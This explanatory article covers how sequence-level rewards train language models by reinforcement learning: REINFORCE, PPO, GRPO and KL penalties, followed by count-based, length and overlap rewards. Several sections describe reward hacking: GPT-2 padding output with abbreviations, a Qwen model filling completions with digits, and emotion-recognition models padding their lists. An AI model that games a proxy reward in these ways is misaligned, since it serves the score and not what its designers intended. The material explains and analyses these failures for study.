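# Sequence-level reward functions for reinforcement learning of language models

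## How a single score for a finished text trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict a large body of existing writing. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes texts, something outside the model gives each finished text a score, and an update to the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) makes high-scoring texts more probable and low-scoring texts less probable. A sequence-level reward is a single score for the whole text, with no separate scores for its sentences or words. It may come from a program that counts characters, a unit test, a person clicking a button, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts such a score, usually after training on human comparisons. The training procedure is much the same in all these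 cases because it uses only the number, not its source.

The RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers token by token. Reinforcement learning works on whole responses, needs no example answer, and also gives negative feedback about the kinds of response to avoid.

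### Writing as a series of decisions

Language models read and write tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. A common word may be a single token, while a rare word may be split into several, and punctuation marks have their own tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with a list of 50,257 tokens. To write, the model computes the probability of each token coming next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point.

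In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, which gives each action a probability in each state, is the language model, and an episode is one finished text. The course page *PPO and RLHF*, from arena-in-12-weeks, compares this with CartPole, a small control task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart and receives one point for every step. With a sequence-level reward, a language model receives zero for every token until the last, when it receives the whole score.

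Write x for the prompt, y for a finished text with tokens y_1 to y_T, and s_t for the state just before token t. The probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y_1 | s_1) + log π(y_2 | s_2) + … + log π(y_T | s_T)

A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. That is too many to score, so training has to use samples.

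### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the expected reward, the average score of the texts that the policy writes. For one prompt, with θ standing for the parameters, that is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y)·r(y)

where the sum runs over all texts and r(y) is the score. The gradient ∇J is the direction in parameter space in which a small step raises J fastest. Once a text exists its score does not depend on θ, so the gradient falls only on the probabilities:

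∇J = Σ_y r(y)·∇π_θ(y)

That is still a sum over 10^470 texts. A rule of calculus makes it usable. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, which rearranges to ∇π = π·∇log π. Substituting gives

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y)·r(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = E[ r(y)·∇log π_θ(y) ]

The right-hand side is an average over texts that the policy generates, so the trainer can estimate it from a sample. The trainer draws texts, scores them, and computes the direction that would make each one more probable. It then multiplies each direction by that text's score and averages the results. This estimator comes from the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

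The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing derivatives in a neural network, runs through the language model but not the scorer. The scorer can therefore be a step function, such as a test that a program either passes or fails, or a human judgment that no one could write down as a formula. Training can run with any scorer that returns a number, even a faulty one. However, a differentiable loss gives the direction in which to change each output, whereas here the trainer gets only one number per text and has to find the direction by trial.

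The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the same score multiplies every token's term. A good opening and a clumsy ending in the same text are therefore both made more likely or both made less likely. It takes many samples to distinguish the tokens that helped from those that just happened to be there, because the difference is that the helpful ones appear more often in high-scoring texts.

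### Baselines, advantages and the assignment of credit

Suppose two texts score 7 and 8. Both multipliers are positive, so the raw estimator pushes both texts up, and the difference between them gets lost in the noise. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, some estimate of the score to expect. With b = 7.5 the multipliers become −0.5 and +0.5. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, since

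E[ b·∇log π(y) ] = b·Σ_y ∇π(y) = b·∇(Σ_y π(y)) = b·∇1 = 0

This holds as long as b does not depend on the action being scored. The result of the subtraction is the advantage, which measures how much better the text or token did than expected. Training makes the sampled choice more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

One way to get a baseline is to train a critic, a second network (or a second output on the same network) that estimates the final score from each state s. This estimate is written V(s). It can also be used to guess which tokens deserve credit for the score. The one-step advantage of a token is the critic's estimate after the token minus its estimate before it. For the last token, the actual reward replaces the estimate after it.

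arena-in-12-weeks works this through for a tiny completion, "Hi", ".", "!", with value estimates 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 before the tokens and a final reward of 2.0. The right-hand column is an addition for comparison. It uses the final reward minus the estimate before each token.

| Token | Estimate before | Estimate or reward after | One-step advantage | Final reward minus estimate before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
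| Hi | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| ! | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With one-step estimates, "Hi" has a small positive advantage, the full stop a small negative one, and the exclamation mark a large positive one. The three advantages add up to 1.8, which is the final reward minus the first estimate. The method therefore divides this total among the tokens, and the division depends entirely on the critic's estimates. If the critic is poor, the last token can get most of the credit simply because the score arrives there. Using the final reward at every token avoids that error but brings back the noise, and the full stop is now reinforced along with the other tokens.

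Generalized advantage estimation is a compromise between ignoring later prediction errors and counting them in full. A token's advantage is its own prediction error plus those of later tokens, each multiplied by λ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every token of distance. With λ = 0.95, a typical value, and no discount for delay, the advantages in this example would be about 1.65, 1.42 and 1.60.

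### PPO: limiting the step

Sampling texts from a large model is slow, so trainers like to use each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that repeated updates on the same data often led to destructively large changes. Their method, PPO, tracks for every sampled token the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the batch was written:

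ratio_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

It then maximizes the average of

min( ratio_t·A_t , clip(ratio_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_t )

where A_t is the advantage and "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range. A common ε is 0.2. Take a token with an old probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +1. Raising its probability to 0.12 lifts the term from 1 to 1.2. Raising it to 0.15 adds nothing more, so the push stops. For a token with advantage −1 the push stops once the probability has fallen to 0.08. A change in the wrong direction keeps its full slope, and later updates can correct it.

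Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2. With no clipping or penalty, it was −0.39, because training on one task ended far worse than random. The tests used simulated robots and small networks, so they are better evidence for clipping in general than for any particular setting for text.

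Clipping removes the incentive for large policy changes within one batch, but it does not limit the total change over training. The "old" policy is replaced with each new batch, so over hundreds of batches the model can drift far from its starting point if doing so keeps increasing the reward.

### GRPO: comparing texts with their neighbours

In PPO the critic is typically another network of about the same size as the policy, which takes a good deal of memory. It is also hard to train accurately when the only score comes at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the critic and introduced GRPO. The policy writes a group of G texts for the same prompt, the scorer gives them rewards r_1 to r_G, and the advantage of text i is

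A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in text i gets this same advantage. The rest of the method is PPO's clipped objective plus a KL penalty, which the next sub-section explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 texts for each of about 144,000 questions and scored them with a reward model. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 88.2% of problems on GSM8K (school word problems) and 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The paper also tried process supervision, which scores each reasoning step instead of giving the whole text a single score.

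If one text in a GRPO group of four scores 1 and the other three score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful text gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Multiplying every reward by a hundred or adding ten to each would not change these advantages, because they depend only on how the scores in the group compare with each other. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify tiny differences. In a group of two, scores of 7.00 and 7.01 give advantages of −1 and +1, just as scores of 0 and 1 would, so the policy trains on noise if the scorer's last decimal place is unreliable.

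At the other extreme, all texts in a group get the same score. Then r_i equals the mean for every i, every numerator is zero, and the reward part of the gradient vanishes, even if every score is correct. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the result is zero rather than zero divided by zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the loss curve and the accuracy can look stable while this happens.

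When rewards are 0 or 1, all G texts in a group often get the same reward. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is under 1% at p = 0.5, but 43% at p = 0.9 and 66% at p = 0.05. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the expected variance of rewards within a group as p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G, which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

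In practice, GRPO can lose much of its training signal to groups whose texts all score the same. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined the logs of one GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight and found these zero-variance groups in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% near the end. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the paper edition of the RLHF Book, notes that GRPO runs often draw far more samples per prompt than other methods, because comparisons within a group are their only source of information. Another remedy is to discard the uniform groups. *COPO* (2025) describes this filtering in DAPO, a GRPO variant, but objects that the discarded texts still hold useful information about the overall direction of training.

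### The KL penalty and the policy it leads to

Something has to keep the policy near ordinary language while the reward pulls on it. The usual device is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model π_ref, together with a charge for moving away from it. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

with the average taken over texts that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and large when the policy often writes texts that the reference model would hardly ever write. Training then maximizes

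E[ r(y) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the weight β sets how much reward a given departure must earn to be worth making.

Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty in the reward, training on r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). They wanted it to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the policy producing the kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style experiments, people judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. GRPO instead adds the penalty directly to the loss to avoid complicating the calculation of the advantages.

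The objective has an exact optimum, and the derivation takes a few lines. Write both terms as a single average and take out a factor of −β:

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β·E[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β ]

= −β·E[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum over all texts and define

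π⋆(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Then the objective becomes

β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π⋆, so π⋆ is the one best policy. It is the reference model with each text's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior, the reward provides the evidence, and β determines how strong that evidence is.

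A hypothetical example with three texts shows how much depends on β. The reference model writes a bland text with probability 0.70, a good one with probability 0.29, and a bad one with probability 0.01. The score used in training is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the true reward. The proxy reward is 0 for the bland text, 1 for the good text, and, because of a flaw in the scorer, 5 for the bad text. The true reward is the same for the first two texts but −1 for the bad one.

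| β | Bland text | Good text | Overrated bad text | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2.76 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.95 | −0.98 |

The multiplier on the bad text is exp(5/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 5, about 148 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.5. A text that the reference model writes once in a hundred tries stays uncommon under the first multiplier but not under the other two. The bad text overtakes the bland one when exp(5/β) exceeds 70, the ratio of their starting probabilities, which happens when β falls below about 1.18. The penalty depends on how rare a text is under the reference model and not on its quality, so it protects against a scorer's mistakes to the extent that the overrated texts are ones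 the reference model seldom writes.

Training only approximates π⋆, because it relies on samples, stops after a finite number of steps, and uses a finite network that may be unable to represent π⋆. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

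### Reward hacking, over-optimization and mode collapse

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the designer wanted. The standard example, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, predates its use with language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) presented it as a case of a misspecified reward. In DeepMind's (2020) retelling, the player was meant to finish the race quickly, and the program got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The learning process worked correctly, since circling was the better policy under the reward as written. Similarly, the flawed scorer in the table gives the bad text the higher score.

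Over-optimization means training past the point at which further gains in the proxy reward lower the true reward. The last two columns of the table show an example. Light optimization pressure (β = 5) improves both averages, because the good text adds more than the bad text takes away. By β = 1, the proxy average has risen to eight times its starting value and the true average has fallen below zero. A flawed score can therefore be useful for a while, but a rising reward curve doesn't show when it has stopped being useful. Experiments with a known true reward have measured the point at which the true reward starts to fall. The RLHF Book attributes the problem to the reward being at best a proxy, and gives this as the reason the optimization needs some restraint, such as a KL penalty.

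Mode collapse is a loss of variety in which the policy produces nearly the same text again and again. Korbak and colleagues observe that if one text has the highest score, the policy with the highest expected reward writes that text every time, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Plain reward maximization gives the policy no incentive to preserve the range of texts that the original model could produce.

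*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses a different difficulty, which arises when rewards are 0 or 1. All correct texts then receive the same reward, so a policy that repeats one correct answer scores as high as a policy that keeps all the correct answers in their original proportions. A small KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of variety. As β shrinks toward zero, the ideal policy π⋆ approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the correct ones in their original proportions.

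Dymetman argues that it is not, because real networks usually cannot represent that filtered model exactly and can only approximate it. His toy example has five texts, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps almost the original mix of correct answers, while another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single text. When β is small enough (below about 0.06, calculated from his example), the objective is higher for the repetitive policy, because the five-point gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of variety. He connects this with reports that training on checked answers improves a model's first attempt but reduces the share of problems it solves in many attempts, sometimes below that of the original model.

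*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective, which the KL term only counteracts, and only when carefully tuned. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that repeating a frequent answer receives less reward. The target is then a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and the KL penalty only has to keep the policy close to the reference model.

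## Counting full stops, characters and words

The simplest sequence-level reward is a program's count of something in the finished text, such as full stops, characters or words. Nobody has to label data or train a reward model, and anyone can check the score by hand. A higher count may not make the text better, and in the simplest cases it plainly doesn't. Count rewards are still good for watching the training process, because it is always clear what they measure.

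### The full-stop exercise

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) trains people for technical work on AI safety. One of its exercises uses PPO to train GPT-2, with the number of full stops in the output as the reward. A companion course, arena-in-12-weeks, sets this exercise in week eight as a smoke test, a quick check of whether the training code works at all.

The policy and the critic share almost the whole network. The critic is a small added "value head" (two linear layers with a simple non-linear step between them) that takes GPT-2's internal activations at each position as input. Once a completion is finished, the reward function turns the tokens back into text and counts the full stops. The objective includes PPO's clipped term, a loss for the critic, an entropy bonus that slightly favors spread-out next-token probabilities, and a KL penalty. Here the KL penalty is computed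 from the entire next-token distributions of the policy and the reference model at every generated position.

Without the KL penalty, the model learns to write "U.S.", "Python 2.7.12" and short, choppy sentences, and eventually its text no longer reads like language. With the penalty, it can raise its score while still sounding like the original GPT-2. arena-in-12-weeks describes these outcomes without giving counts or learning curves. It leaves a controlled comparison to the student as an optional task, with both runs using the same starting checkpoint, prompts, random seed, sampling settings and number of updates.

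Abbreviations and version numbers appear because training can only reinforce texts that the policy has sampled. GPT-2 learned from web pages, where full stops are most common in abbreviations, software versions and very short sentences. Early in training, the completions with the most full stops therefore tend to contain these things. An unbroken row of full stops would score higher, but the untrained model rarely writes one, so the policy has to reach that output gradually.

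### How many full stops to expect

As a simplified model, suppose the reference model writes T tokens, each of which is a full stop with probability p, independently of the others. A text with k full stops then has probability proportional to p^k·(1 − p)^(T − k) and reward k.

With r = k, the optimum under a KL penalty, π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), becomes

π⋆(y) ∝ p^k·(1 − p)^(T − k)·e^(k/β) = (p·e^(1/β))^k·(1 − p)^(T − k)

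Each full stop contributes a factor p·e^(1/β) and each other token a factor 1 − p, exactly as before except that the first factor is larger. The tokens therefore stay independent under the new policy, and rescaling can happen one token at a time. The new probability of a full stop is

p' = p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β))

and the expected count is T·p'. With p = 0.05 and 30 tokens:

| β | Multiplier e^(1/β) | Probability of a full stop | Expected count |
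|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.13 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.28 | 8.4 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.74 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.999 | 30 |

Halving β from 2 to 1 adds between one and two full stops to the text, while halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 adds almost fourteen. The change is steepest around the point where p·e^(1/β) equals 1 − p and half of all tokens are full stops. For p = 0.05, this happens at β ≈ 0.34. A student who tunes β by trial can therefore go from slightly clipped prose to unusable text in one step.

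The independence assumption is wrong for real text, and this affects what the model learns. GPT-2 gives a full stop a tiny probability after "the" and a very high one after "U.S". Always writing a full stop where the reference model gives it a probability of 0.05 adds log(1/0.05), or about 3.0, to the KL divergence. Where the reference probability is 0.9, it adds about 0.1. The reward is one point in both places. The KL penalty therefore favors steering the text towards places where a full stop adds little divergence. The simplified model has no such places, since every full stop in it adds the same amount.

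The formula also assumes that each token contains at most one full stop. Some tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, such as the ellipsis, contain several, and a reward that counts characters counts each one, so 30 tokens can hold more than 30 full stops. The formula describes the best possible policy, but PPO stops after a limited number of updates and may still be far from that policy.

### Rescaling the reward

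The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the reward by c turns exp(r/β) into exp(c·r/β), which is equivalent to dividing β by c. For example, rewarding the fraction of the 30 tokens that are full stops, instead of their number, divides the reward by 30. A nominal β of 0.1 then acts like a β of 3, and the expected count drops from 30 to about 2. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

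Many trainers divide rewards by their standard deviation within the batch. The effective β is then the nominal β times that standard deviation, which changes during training. In the simplified model, the standard deviation of the count starts at about 1.2 and grows as full stops become more common (up to the halfway point), so the penalty gets stronger as the policy starts to drift. With a nominal β of 0.5, training would settle at about 4 full stops, not the 8.4 in the table. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has the same effect, separately for each prompt.

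### A target of twenty characters

The full-stop reward always pays for more. A target length looks safer, since there is a right amount and the score falls off on both sides of it. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, describes what happened when its author tried one on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The task was to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters, and the reward was

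r(y) = −|20 − number of characters in y|

so that the best possible score is 0. The code came almost unchanged from the introductory example for Hugging Face's GRPO trainer. The author added a KL penalty with β = 0.001 and ran it on four H100 processors. The trainer sampled eight completions per prompt and cut each one off at 256 tokens.

Less than 1% of the way through the dataset, the model was filling every completion up to the limit with random numbers. The average reward and its standard deviation both went flat. According to the post, all eight completions had the same length, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped improving.

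This explanation depends on the completions being strings of digits. The reward counts characters and the limit counts tokens, but Qwen2.5's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so any string of 256 digits is both 256 tokens and 256 characters long and scores exactly −236. Eight pieces of English cut off at 256 tokens would differ in length by dozens of characters, so GRPO would still have had differences in reward to learn from.

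The same detail suggests how the model got there. At roughly four characters per token, English prose that runs to the limit is about 1,000 characters long and scores near −1,000. Replacing the words with digits, without stopping any earlier, raises the score to −236. Stopping early would have been far better, since even an 80-character summary scores −60. But once none of the eight completions stops before the limit, no sample is left to show that stopping early raises the score. This is a guess, since nobody has analyzed the run, and an update that was too large could have done the same damage.

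The penalty was much too weak to restrain the model. If the lengths in a group have a standard deviation of 100 characters, a β of 0.001 is equivalent to 0.1 when the reward is measured in characters. One character nearer to the target then multiplies a text's ideal probability by e^10, or about 22,000. The ideal policy under this objective writes texts of 20 characters. The run's output was far from that optimum, so this is a failure of search at least as much as a failure of the reward. The full-stop model, by contrast, does produce what its reward favours.

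After the collapse, the KL divergence was high at first, then fell to around 0.05 and stayed there. The post explains that with all advantages at zero, the penalty was the only part of the objective left. The divergence could fall this low without the model returning to ordinary text of varied length, because Hugging Face's trainer reports it per token. Over 256 tokens, 0.05 comes to about 13 for the whole text, which is enough to allow a text that the original model would hardly ever write. After the first few dozen digits, the original model would probably carry on with digits too, so most of the string adds very little to the divergence.

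The post suggests a larger model, a better system prompt, a lower token limit, a higher β, or a language-model judge that marks down incoherent output. It doesn't report trying any of them. The result comes from one informal run with one random seed, so it can't show how often the collapse would happen.

### Instructions that a program can check

Developers also use counts for practical purposes. People often ask for an answer in under 100 words, without commas, or with a certain word used three times, and a few lines of code can check whether the answer complies. IFEval, the standard test of how well models follow such constraints, has 25 templates for them. The Allen Institute for AI used similar constraints as one source of reward in the last stage of training Tülu 3, its family of open models.

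Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on those 25 templates. They wrote 58 new ones for a benchmark called IFBench, among them a fixed ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time that scored above 80% on IFEval scored below 50% on the new set. The researchers then wrote 29 further constraints for training only, attached up to six constraints to each prompt, and trained with GRPO on 16 completions per prompt. The reward is a weighted sum over the constraints:

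r(y) = Σ_i (1 if y satisfies constraint i, otherwise 0)·(multiplier_i)·(weight_i)

With equal weights, the reward is the number of constraints satisfied. Partial credit makes it less likely that every completion in a GRPO group gets the same score. In a related experiment with up to five constraints per prompt, Llama 3 8B satisfied all of them in 6% of its completions. At that rate, a group of 16 completions would contain no successes about 37% of the time, and an all-or-nothing reward would score them all the same.

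Starting from the version of Tülu 3 8B that had not yet had its own reinforcement learning, the training had these effects (all figures are percentages):

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (unseen constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answer quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

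The IFBench gain is the more interesting of the first two because none of those constraints appeared in training, so the model had learned something more general than its 54 training templates. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though the benchmarks never use more than three at once. Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the numbers in the templates. When they trained on limits of, say, 20 to 40 sentences and tested on 1 to 20, scores were lower than when the two ranges matched. A training range that contained the test range and went beyond it did as well as a matching one, and often better.

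Pyatkin and colleagues say that the training "slightly harms" other evaluations such as AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference system. But the score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, a drop of more than a third, which is not slight. Their own example suggests where the loss might come from. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, many models write a decent recipe and break the rule. The trained models tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe, since the reward contains no term for the recipe's quality. The researchers suggest adding a score from a preference reward model to balance the two.

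A second run supports the same conclusion. It started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained as an assistant. After the run, the model scored 53.7% on IFBench, well above the Tülu model, but only 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2, so it had learned to satisfy constraints without becoming a useful assistant.

Many constraints that people care about, such as a formal tone, can't be checked by counting. *VerIF* (2025) handles both kinds by combining code checks with verdicts from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The combination scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the code checks and 74.7% without the language model. On CFBench, a broader test of constraints, removing the code checks made almost no difference (73% against 72%), but removing the language model lowered the score to 59%. Counting alone therefore seems to leave a good deal of instruction following untrained,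 though these are single scores with no error bars.

### Length targets for reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes computing time. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, wanted users to be able to control how much computing time a model uses. The prompt states a length, and the reward combines the correctness of the answer with how closely the model kept to that length. After training, changing the stated length smoothly trades accuracy against computing time. Aggarwal and Welleck also report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the much larger GPT-4o when both reasoned at the same length.

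This differs from the 20-character reward in two ways. The target changes from prompt to prompt, so no single habit, such as always writing 1,000 tokens, can do well everywhere. And length is only part of the score, which raises the question of how much it should weigh. A simple version of such a reward is

r(y) = c − α·|N − n|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, N is the requested length in tokens, and n is the actual length. Take a problem that the model can solve only with 3,000 tokens, in a prompt that asks for 1,000. Solving it and overrunning scores 1 − 2,000·α. Giving up at 1,000 tokens with a wrong answer scores 0. The two are equal at α = 0.0005. Below that, training favours the correct answer, and above it, the punctual wrong one. Both are defensible, since some users would rather have the answer and others have a fixed budget, but whoever picks α is choosing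 between them.

The South Korean company Naver used this method in a full-scale system, described in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). The developers added an instruction to each prompt to think for at most N tokens. To speed up learning, they drew N from five values between 1,024 and 16,384, whereas Aggarwal and Welleck had drawn it at random from 100 to 4,000. The first 300 or so training steps rewarded the model for matching the length exactly. The next 100 or so treated the length as an upper limit, to shorten the reasoning where possible. The order makes sense, because a model has to connect the number in the prompt with the length of its own output before it can follow a limit.

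### Extra words in emotion recognition

A reward can also lack a count that it needs. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to list the emotions of a person in a short video, with no fixed vocabulary. The reward measured how well the model's list agreed with lists made by human annotators.

The scoring program reduces each word to its base form and merges synonyms, because "joyful" and "happy" are both good descriptions of the same face and exact matching would treat them as different. It then looks up each word on an emotion wheel, a chart with a few basic emotions at the centre and finer shades around them, and replaces the word with the basic emotion it belongs to. After removing duplicates, the program compares the model's set of basic emotions with the annotators' set. It computes precision (the share of the model's set that is in the annotators' set), recall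 (the share of the annotators' set that is in the model's set), and the F-score, which is 2·precision·recall / (precision + recall). The final reward is the average F-score over five wheels.

During training, the lists grew long and repetitive. Lian and colleagues give two reasons: synonyms don't affect the score, and more words mean more chances of a match. If a model writes "happy, joyful, glad, cheerful", the program counts one emotion, so the three extra words don't lower the score. The second reason is true only up to a point, because a wrong emotion lowers precision. Suppose the annotators' list reduces to two basic emotions and the model has named one of them. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and the F-score is 0.67. Adding a guess at the second emotion raises the score to 1 if the guess is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever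 the chance of being right is above one in three, which is not hard to achieve with only a few basic emotions to choose from.

The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty for long lists. With m words in the annotators' list and n in the model's, they tried three versions, which apply only when n is greater than m:

- P1 = 1 / (n − m + 1)
- P2 = m / n
- P3 = log m / log n

For three annotated words and six predicted ones, P1, P2 and P3 reduce the reward to 25%, 50% and 61% of its value. Lian and colleagues describe P3 as the mildest, and it usually is. But if the annotators gave only one word, log m is zero, so P3 as written removes the whole reward for any answer of two or more words. P1 and P2 would only halve the reward for a two-word answer.

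All three versions stopped the overlong lists, at very little cost:

| Training | Score on OV-MERD+ |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 68.39 |
| With P1 | 67.60 |
| With P2 | 67.79 |
| With P3 | 68.05 |

The small gap between the penalized and unpenalized models may not be a real loss, since the test uses the same scoring program that failed to catch the padding. P2 and P3 averaged 68.05 and 68.00 over three runs, too close to favor either. P1, a harsh rule that halves the score for a single extra word, did worse. Its reward deteriorated during training, and the researchers advise against using it.

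In closely related work, *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that they removed the KL penalty because it held performance back. That left only the length penalty in the reward to discourage long lists. A KL penalty would have been poorly targeted for this anyway, since it also penalizes the changes that make the answers more accurate.

The length penalty did not prevent the training from lowering scores on sentiment analysis, where the model only has to judge whether someone feels positive or negative. In a wider set of tests, scores fell on all four sentiment datasets, by between 0.2 and 1.9 points, although recognition of basic emotions improved a lot, from 78.8 to 93.8 on one dataset. Lian and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the model's habit of naming fine shades of emotion where one plain word would have done.

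## Counting word overlap with a reference text: BLEU and ROUGE

The emotion reward compared a model's list of words with lists people had written. Researchers in translation and summarization had long scored whole sentences in a similar way, by counting the words and phrases a system's output shares with a human-written reference text. The best-known of these scores are BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Some earlier systems were trained directly on such scores, but neural networks that generated text were usually trained only to predict the next word.

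*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes two problems with standard training. The first is exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word from the preceding words of a reference text, but in use it has to continue from its own words. An early mistake can lead to a context that training didn't cover, where the model makes further mistakes. The second problem is that the training loss is computed one word at a time, while BLEU and ROUGE score the finished text and have no usable derivative. The policy gradient addresses both problems, because the model trains on texts it wrote itself and the reward doesn't need to be differentiable.

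### Scoring a sentence by hand

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. BLEU starts from the precision p_n, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as often as the reference contains it, so "the the the" can't earn full marks. The score combines the precisions for one to four words:

BLEU = BP·(p_1·p_2·p_3·p_4)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) when an output of c words is shorter than a reference of r words. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only a few words that were likely to be in the reference.

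ROUGE is a family of scores based on recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, though many papers report the F-score instead. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Take the reference "The committee rejected the plan on Monday" and the output "The committee approved the plan on Monday". Six of the output's seven words match, four of its six pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four runs of four. The lengths are equal, so BP is 1 and

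BLEU = (6/7 · 4/6 · 2/5 · 1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.49

Here is how that output compares with a fragment and with a correct paraphrase:

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the plan on Monday | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| The plan on Monday | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| The panel turned down the proposal on Monday | 0 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

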